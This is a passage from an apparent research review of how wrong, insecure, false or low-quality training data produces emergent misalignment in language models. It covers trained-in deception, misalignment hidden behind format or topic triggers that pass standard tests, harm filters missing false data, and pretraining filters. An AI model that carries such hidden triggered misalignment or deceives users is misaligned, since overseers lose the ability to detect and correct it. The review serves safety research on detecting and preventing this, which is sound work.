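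The experiment differs from that of Ouyang and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% to 90% | 100% |
| Training | 1,500 updates of 4 examples | 43 updates of 128 examples |
| Test | One answer to each general question | Three completions of each of 240 unfinished sentences |
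| Definition of misalignment | A judge rates the answer 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm | Scores are significantly worse than after training on secure code |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each paper summarises its results. Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment at 10%, despite what their conclusion says. The figure of 2 in 12 applies only to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. Misalignment appeared on average about 39% of the way through training, and early stopping could not prevent it in any of the models while keeping 90% of the task performance. One reason may be that several test prompts concern safety and harm, which reckless medical advice affects directly.

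Early stopping is also less useful for scraped data than these figures suggest. The main experiment trained models to write insecure code, so a model stopped at 93% had learned to do that without becoming broadly misaligned. A developer whose data contains insecure code by accident wants to avoid both the insecure code and the misalignment. Removing the bad examples could prevent both, whereas stopping early also limits what the model learns from the good ones. "Safe" here means only that 720 completions showed no statistically significant difference, so a small amount of misalignment could remain.

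Loss of truthfulness was more common than broad misalignment. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs after the models were trained on code, while alignment test scores fell significantly in 7. Early stopping could have prevented the TruthfulQA drop in 11 of the 13 runs with almost no loss of task performance.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automatic tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it more often invented facts about events after its training data ended and gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. So a developer who checked only for malicious answers could miss an increase in hallucination.

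### Mistakes that people made

The wrong answers in all these mixtures came from models that had instructions to produce them, or from sets built to be wrong. Most errors in scraped text come from people who were trying to be right. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of data too:

- 5,039 low-quality human answers to mathematics questions
- 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code, for which GPT-4o wrote the missing prompts
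- 1,876 faulty question-answer pairs, such as an answer that refers to a graph the model cannot see

Wang and colleagues compared each dataset with better human-written data of the same kind. Some of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, but these models also gave many incoherent ones. Among the models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. The bad datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

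The main problem was probably a mismatch between how people write and how GPT-4o writes. When GPT-4o minimally reworded four of the datasets, the models trained on them were more coherent and less misaligned.

These results are encouraging for scraped data, but Wang and colleagues saw misalignment increase in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. That model already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled that rate. They also note that more clearly malicious human text might still cause true emergent misalignment.

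A later experiment on real answers is less encouraging. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

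The results may differ because of the models or the scoring. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to score harmlessness independently of coherence, so a garbled but harmful answer counted against the model, whereas Wang and colleagues would have excluded it. Downvotes are also an imperfect sign of error, since people downvote answers for being rude or off-topic.

Both studies found that good human answers can cause some of the same damage as bad ones. If so, removing only the bad answers can prevent just part of the damage. Neither study trained a model on a mixed human-written set before and after filtering.

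### Training a model against what it already represents as true

Bad medical advice is both wrong and dangerous. To separate the two, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used wrong answers with no harmful content about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote a wrong answer to each question and then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the answers into five sets. In the trivia examples, a mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one places it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

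They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set and asked it unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and more than 60% of the time after training on the worst. Misalignment also increased as the errors got worse in the other three subjects, while general knowledge and other abilities changed little.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain this by what the model "believes". One of their two measures of belief is the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. The less probability the original model gave to the kind of answer in the training set, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 in each subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions.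 The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The graded sets alone cannot establish this, because very wrong answers are also stranger. The persona explanation would fit the results equally well, since a character who says that the Eiffel Tower is floating at sea is probably joking or lying. The results also seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found subtle errors slightly worse than obvious ones. However, the subtle errors in that study were still harmful advice, and GPT-4o may have detected that they were wrong, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

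### One false fact, two framings

A second experiment kept the false claim the same and changed how the training data presented it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model already represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016. For each fact, a model answered 120 questions as if the opposite had happened, under one of two sets of instructions:

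- In the *instructed-false* version, the instructions told the model to answer questions on this subject incorrectly, based on the claim that Remain had won, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- In the *immersive-false* version, they described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers deleted the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and answers. They also made a matching set of true answers for each version.

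To measure how much of the original belief survived, they used a truthfulness probe. This is a simple formula, fitted in advance, that takes the model's internal representation of a statement and scores how true the model represents it to be. For each fact they calculated

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated text}}$$

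For example, if the true statements average 1.5, the false ones average 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the surviving belief is 2. If the false statements score higher, the result is negative, meaning the new claim has displaced the old one.

Every fine-tuned model stated the false fact when asked. Among the models trained on instructed-false data, those that retained more belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other.

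Immersive-false data usually left the surviving belief below zero and caused less misalignment. This was true for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, although the gap was tiny for a few facts.

Surviving belief probably does not fully explain the misalignment. When two models had the same surviving belief, the one trained on instructed-false data still tended to be more misaligned. Its training answers came from a model instructed to deceive, and their wording may have kept traces of that role.

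Wang and colleagues considered a similar possibility for bad advice, that it causes misalignment because it carries traces of the deceptive model that wrote it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for some of them. Rewarding wrong answers still made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned, although it had no deceptive model's writing to imitate. Such traces are therefore not necessary for the effect, but they could still add to it.

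### What filters detected

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then checked whether two content filters would flag the false-fact data for seven of the facts. One was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and the other was GPT-4o, which rated each answer for harm. For comparison, they also screened good and bad advice:

| Training set | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
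| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Most-flagged set of false facts | 2.25% | 1.25% |

Both filters caught most of the openly harmful advice and almost none of the false facts. Llama Guard also flagged nearly half of the prudent financial advice, probably because of its subject.

Both filters screened for harm, and a statement that Britain stayed in the European Union is false but not harmful. A judge that checked the answers for truth would probably have caught many of the false ones. The result therefore shows that a harm filter is poor at catching falsehoods, but it doesn't show that content filters in general must miss them.

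The researchers also tried persona vectors. Each vector is a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Before training on a dataset, a developer can measure how far it lies in each direction. Both kinds of false-fact data scored higher than their true counterparts on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but the scores did not reliably predict which kind would do more damage.

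Sycophancy was a partial exception, since the instructed-false data scored higher on it for all seven facts. The researchers do not trust this as a warning sign, because the instructions told the model to assert the claim without qualification and the vector may have detected only that compliant style.

A developer who wants to remove all false data would only need to detect it, so ranking the false sets would matter less. But these scores were measured against a matching set of true answers, which a developer with scraped data does not have. Raw scores depend heavily on the subject. Across the 20 graded sets on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the dishonesty score had almost no correlation with the misalignment that followed (0.05), although it rose with wrongness within each subject. The machiavellianism score correlated much more strongly (0.78), but the researchers found no single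 threshold that would work for every subject.

These tests all measure detection. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not retrain without the flagged data, and they screened whole datasets rather than single bad examples among good ones. The retraining test in *Concept Influence* comes closer to testing a filter on wrong answers, since one of its four mixtures was half insecure code and another was half mistaken mathematics.

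Correcting a bad example may sometimes work better than deleting it. Epifano cites an experiment by Xiao and Aranguri on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. Swapping the labels of the most suspect pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only at the largest number of pairs Xiao and Aranguri tried.

### When a true update looks false

If damage depends on what the model already represents as true, accurate data could cause it too. For example, Germany legalised recreational cannabis for adults in April 2024. A model whose training text ended in 2023 would have learned that the drug was illegal there, so a correct statement of the new law would contradict what it had learned, as a false statement would. An unknown fact, such as the opening date of a village library, is different because the model has no strong answer for it to contradict.

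Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this as a risk of updating models but did not test it. They dropped candidate facts about events after the model's training cutoff, because the model had never represented the true outcome as true. All their experiments taught the model something false in place of something true. A genuine update might be easier for a model to learn, since other new text would be consistent with it.

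The possibility still creates a problem for filters, because removing whatever contradicts the model would remove corrections and recent news along with errors. The results on immersive data suggest instead keeping the update and adding an account of what changed, when and why. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking whether the model represents a new fact as true, not only whether it can repeat it.

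### Repair with good examples

Developers can also try to repair a misaligned model with more training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level even after 180 training steps.

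In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a superficial difference between datasets can make such repairs look more effective than they are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The result needs replication because they used only one model and eight test questions.

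Training on good examples can also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. The model could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained code-related cues.

Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar effect. The researchers combined insecure code with ordinary chat and tested each model twice, once with plain questions and once with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text:

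| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the Python format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. A topic can also trigger misalignment. After training on recipes in which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

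Scraped data could easily produce this pattern, because its errors often come from particular websites, subjects or formats. Plain test questions might then show no difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model, even if the filter had removed a real problem. A fair test would also include prompts that resemble the removed data.

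## Low-quality web text in continual pretraining

Bad advice and insecure code enter a training set as answers for the model to imitate. The plain text that developers scrape for continual pretraining is often shallow rather than false or openly harmful, but training on it could still weaken a model's refusals or reasoning.

Developers usually screen web text automatically. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updating models with 6 billion to 40 billion tokens of recent web pages that scored highly for educational value. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information before a model's initial training. None of these steps checks whether the claims on a page are true.

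### Two definitions of junk

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested the effect of shallow text with posts from Twitter, now called X. They started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways:

| Definition | Junk | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes | More than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts, replies or quotes |
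| Semantic | Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories | Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as high-quality |

Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels 76% of the time.

The researchers matched the junk and control sets at about 1.22 million tokens each and also mixed them in different proportions. They trained four chat models on the tweets for three epochs, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 Alpaca examples, because training on plain text makes a chat model worse at following instructions. For comparison, they gave a model the same Alpaca fine-tuning without training it on the tweets. The experiment is small for continual pretraining. The smaller update described above used 6 billion tokens, about 5,000 times as many.

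### How much each filter helped

One of the two safety tests was AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and Xing and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100. A risk score of 60 therefore does not mean that the model complied with 60% of the requests. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Share of junk in the tweets | Popularity definition | Semantic definition |
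|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.8 | 84.4 |
| 80% | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 20% | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| 0% | 68.0 | 83.8 |

The model trained without tweets scored 61.4. That is already high, probably because fine-tuning on Alpaca had weakened its refusals, as ordinary SFT data often does.

Replacing all the junk tweets with control text lowered the risk on AdvBench by 20.8 points when junk was defined by popularity and by 0.6 when it was defined semantically, so the measured benefit of filtering depended heavily on the definition. On HH-RLHF, the other safety test, which uses prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, the improvements were similar, at 7.4 and 8.4 points. The semantic filter may therefore have some value for safety that AdvBench did not detect.

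Partial cleaning can also achieve nothing. Under the popularity definition, the whole improvement came between 50% and 20% junk. Suppose that a filter catches three quarters of the junk and removes nothing else. If it starts with a set that is 80% junk, half of what remains is still junk, and the table suggests that the risk would barely change (90.6 to 89.0). If it starts with a set that is 50% junk, the share falls to 20% and the risk falls by about 20 points. The same filter looks useless in one case and excellent in the other. (This ignores the smaller training set that a real filter would leave.)

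Even the control tweets made the model less safe. Its risk score on AdvBench rose by 6.6 points after training on the long, unpopular tweets and by 22.4 after training on the "high-quality" ones. Under the semantic definition, nearly all the increase in risk came from training on tweets, regardless of their quality.

### A comparison with random tweets

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same number of tokens from randomly chosen tweets and from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The random tweets are a random-removal control. In the next table, ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions that the model answers after reasoning step by step. RULER tests whether the model can find and use information in a long text.

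| Training text | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 57.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 68.0 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| "High-quality" tweets | 83.8 | 61.8 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

A model trained on tweets chosen by GPT-4o-mini did no better on AdvBench than one trained on random tweets, but it scored 6 points better on HH-RLHF and kept nearly all of its reasoning and reading ability. Training on long, unpopular tweets gave better results than training on random ones on every test, with a 15-point improvement on AdvBench.

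To get that gain, a developer would have to keep only the long, unpopular tweets and discard at least 96% of the collection's text. Tweets with more than 100 tokens made up only 1.3% of the collection and contained about 4% of its text.

Removing only the short, popular tweets would leave an ordinary scrape almost unchanged, because fewer than 3% of the tweets had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Xing and colleagues did not test this filter, but it seems unlikely to bring the risk score far below the 83.1 that random tweets produced.

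### Length or popularity

The popularity definition combines two properties, so Xing and colleagues tested each one separately on Llama 3 8B:

| Property used to select tweets | AdvBench risk, junk | AdvBench risk, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 89.8 | 61.2 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 71.2 | 64.8 | 6.4 |
| Both | 88.8 | 68.0 | 20.8 |

Tweet length accounted for most of the effect on safety. The model trained on long tweets, popular or not, was about as safe as the one trained on no tweets. According to the paper's abstract, popularity is the better indicator of harm, but this is true only of reasoning, where popularity alone lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points and length alone lowered it by 10.0.

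Matching the number of tokens does not remove the effect of length. A set of 1.22 million tokens holds more than 40,000 of the short tweets but at most about 12,000 of the long ones, so the model trains on far more texts that stop after a sentence or two. The harm may come from this brevity rather than from trivial content. If so, a developer might avoid some of the harm by choosing longer documents, without judging their quality.

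### Differences between models

The other three models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, gave less consistent results on AdvBench:

| Model | No tweets | Popularity definition, junk → control | Semantic definition, junk → control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 88.8 → 68.0 | 84.4 → 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 44.4 → 43.2 | 36.4 → 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 88.0 → 71.2 | 79.6 → 74.4 |
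| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 46.4 → 39.0 | 26.2 → 33.8 |

Avoiding short, popular tweets helped all four models, though Qwen2.5 7B barely improved. The semantic filter helped two models by about 5 points and seemed to make Qwen3 4B less safe.

Some of these differences are probably noise. When Xing and colleagues replaced a fifth of the short, popular tweets in Qwen2.5 7B's training data with control text, the model's risk score rose from 44.4 to 61.0. The better data is unlikely to have caused the rise, so the score can apparently move by 15 points or more for other reasons.

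To summarise the results across models, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread $s$ within each group and corrects for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{junk}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Under the popularity definition, AdvBench risk averages 66.9 with junk text and 55.4 with control text, with a spread of about 21. With four models in each group, $g$ is about 0.5, usually considered a medium effect. Under the semantic definition, $g$ is about 0.03. Both values of $g$ are very uncertain with so few models, and no independent team appears to have replicated the study.

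### Whether the damage lasts

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model they had trained only on short, popular tweets. They fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, or trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The gap between it and the model trained without tweets shrank from 27.4 to 17.4 points on AdvBench and from 22.9 to 9 points on RULER, but only from 20 to 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge.

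Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is persistent. Their experiment was a weak test of this for safety, because neither repair set was suited to restoring refusals. Alpaca tends to weaken refusals, and training on C4 alone had raised the AdvBench score from 61.4 to 75.2. They did not try adding a few hundred refusals, which has worked well in SFT experiments.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented much of the loss. The model trained only on junk then scored 87.6 on RULER instead of 71.0. It also learned less from the new text, which is a drawback if the goal is to update it. Shorter training made little difference, since the RULER score had already fallen to 72.3 after one epoch. The researchers did not report safety scores for either change.

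### Filtering before a model's first training

Developers can also filter the text used for a model's first pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch with and without that text. Both training sets had the same number of examples, so size does not explain the results.

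On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of only 2.9 points, but the team calls it a 33% relative reduction, because a model that guesses would score 25%. The calculation compares how far each model is above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Both figures are correct. The filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect, but the unfiltered model had little of it. The team gives each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 43%. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

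In the same project, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the smaller classifier that the team chose. But when Chen and colleagues added Claude as a second filtering stage, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

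O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a much larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents from the training data that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. On a test that scored each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably decline.

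O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subject. The filtered models learned it far less readily than models protected by other methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge. But the filtered models could use the information when it was in the prompt.

Removing text with a broad filter can make a model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted new text best when trained on the raw version. They even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order.

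For now, this is a reason to avoid very strict filters, but not to abandon filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, on a full web crawl, raw text would give better results than filtered text only with about 2,000 times the computation of the largest recent training runs. They also did not test safety.

### Removing knowledge and changing behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and less well for general tendencies. They suggest this could explain why other teams' results on toxic text look so different from theirs. A model cannot explain a laboratory technique it has never learned, but it needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

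In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, one of those teams (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on clean web text, then added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The next table gives the models' toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about demographic groups. "Steering" in the table means adjusting a model's internal signals while it writes.

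| Method used after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but made its toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later methods can target it more easily. Filtering out such text would therefore produce a better model before detoxification but possibly a worse one afterwards.

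The effect of training on 4chan text depends on the method applied afterwards. With SFT, the 4chan-trained model was less than 2 points better than the clean model. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but damaged the 4chan-trained model's general language ability more than the clean model's. The benefit under steering also shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data.

Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising toxic text, which matters if the model will be used as a moderator. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a filter that removed 9% of a large text collection reduced the model's toxic output by about 18% and its ability to identify toxicity by about 1%. That trade-off seems good for most uses.

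*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes rewriting harmful pages to explain why they are harmful, so that the model keeps the historical and scientific facts in them. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that project by fine-tuning them, and those pretrained on filtered data were not consistently more resistant than those pretrained on unfiltered data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), fine-tuning image generators on entirely safe images also increased unsafe output in every model, including those pretrained on filtered images.

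Still, filtering can change behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI systems, about 9% of the documents, on the theory that models learn how an AI behaves partly from stories and articles about AI. They replaced the removed documents with other text, then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations:

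| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, which is evidence against a strict division between knowledge and behaviour. Adding good examples helped far more, even though they made up only about 1% of the data. Part of the improvement on the main questions may come from documents written about similar situations, but the held-out questions had no such documents.

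Adding good examples also worked in continual pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained an existing model on another billion tokens, half of them from stories about well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model that had seen such stories throughout its pretraining. The models were fairly small and chose between two written options, so these results may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

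### Whether low-quality text causes factual errors

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists noisy, outdated and contradictory training data among the possible causes of hallucination. There is little direct evidence from continual pretraining. Dang and colleagues measured factual errors in experiments with invented people, but they tested unfamiliar facts, not low-quality writing.

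Xing and colleagues did not measure hallucination directly. Their closest test of faithfulness was a RULER task in which the model answers questions from passages in a long text. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9 without tweets, 57.1 after training on short, popular tweets and 72.5 after training on long, unpopular ones. Under the semantic definition of junk, it scored 67.6 after training on junk and 77.1 after training on control text. Both filters therefore helped the model use a supplied document, though a wrong answer on this task is not necessarily invented.

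They also used GPT-4o-mini to sort the model's failures on ARC-Challenge by cause. Factual errors accounted for 33.3% of failures after training on short tweets, but only 11.8% after training on short, popular ones. The second figure is lower because that model gave no reasoning in three quarters of its failures, so it had fewer chances to state a false fact. Among the failures that did contain reasoning, about 47% included a factual error for both models.

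Mohri and colleagues argue against filtering but make an exception for text that reads well but is false. They expect that a model would learn the wrong capital if it saw "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, though they did not test this. Such text may be rare for textbook facts. When they used GPT-5 mini to check web pages related to test questions in four academic subjects, at least 12 times as many pages supported the correct answer as contradicted it. This result is less reassuring for obscure people and places, where a single false page may be the only source.

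O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite scientific documents on biological threats to contain errors, then mixed them into the last stage of pretraining. They hoped to further suppress the filtered models' knowledge of these threats, but the false documents often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions, and that errors invented separately for each document did not produce a consistent false belief. If so, a myth that many websites repeat in the same form may do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes, and a filter that rates the quality of each page separately would not detect the repetition.
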